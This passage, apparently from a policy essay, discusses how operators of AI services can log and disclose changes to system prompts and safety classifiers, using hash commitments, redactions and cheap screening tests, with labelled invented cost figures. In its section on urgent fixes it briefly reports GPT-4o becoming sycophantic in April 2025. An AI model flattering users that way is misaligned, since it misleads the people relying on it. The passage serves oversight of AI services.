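To make a sealed commitment, the operator hashes the secret information and logs the hash at the time of the change. For the threshold, the operator generates a long random number, joins it to the threshold and hashes the two together. Without the random number, anyone could hash all 101 two-decimal numbers from 0 to 1 and see which one matches. When the operator later reveals the threshold and the random number, readers can repeat the calculation and confirm that the threshold is the one it committed to. The same method works for a confidential line in a system prompt.

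On the day of the change, a verifier can conclude only that the operator has fixed its account of what it did. People who use the service before the operator opens the commitment get no protection from it. After the opening, researchers can compare the real change with any public statement the operator made. Along with the hash, the operator should log when it will open the commitment, for example after six months or when it retires the classifier. Otherwise, it could open only the commitments that make it look good.

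These methods work best together. For entry B, the operator could publish the overall error rates, seal the threshold until it retires the classifier, and show an auditor the missed requests. For entry A, the operator should normally publish the full text, since disclosing a length limit doesn't help attackers. If a prompt includes a confidential instruction for recognizing fraud, the operator can withhold that line, state its general purpose and report its tested effect. SB 53 similarly lets a developer redact the safety documents it covers to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

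### Cost and delay for a service that changes every day

Suppose an operator makes 100 changes a month, two of which do harm. A full evaluation costs $5,000 and takes two days, while a quick automated test costs $20 and takes an hour. The quick test flags 70% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. (These are invented figures.)

| Policy | Cost per month | Changes that wait two days | Harmful changes with no full evaluation |
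|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of every change | $500,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Quick test, then full evaluation if flagged | About $33,500 | About 6 | About 0.6 |

Screening cuts evaluation costs by 93% and lets most changes go live the same day, but about seven harmful changes a year escape full evaluation. For another $5,000 a month, the operator can reduce that risk by running a monthly full evaluation that compares the whole service with a fixed older version. If the score has fallen, the operator can search that month's changes for the cause. Changes to safeguards against the most serious harms should go straight to a full evaluation, whatever the quick test finds.

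Some changes are too urgent to wait for testing. When OpenAI found that GPT-4o had become sycophantic in April 2025, it changed the system prompt the same night, a Sunday. A rule requiring two days of testing would have kept the more flattering version in service until Tuesday. For urgent fixes, the operator should be able to log the diff immediately and promise test results by a stated date, so that readers can see if it misses the deadline. Returning to an earlier configuration should be quicker still, because the log already contains that version's results.

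An operator could abuse this by calling every change urgent. Readers can count how often it does so, and a regulator could ask for an explanation when urgent changes exceed a certain share of entries, say 5% a month. Small companies may find even the cheaper policy expensive, since a test costs about the same for a service with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. A regulator could require only the diff and the quick test from small companies, unless the service handles something dangerous.
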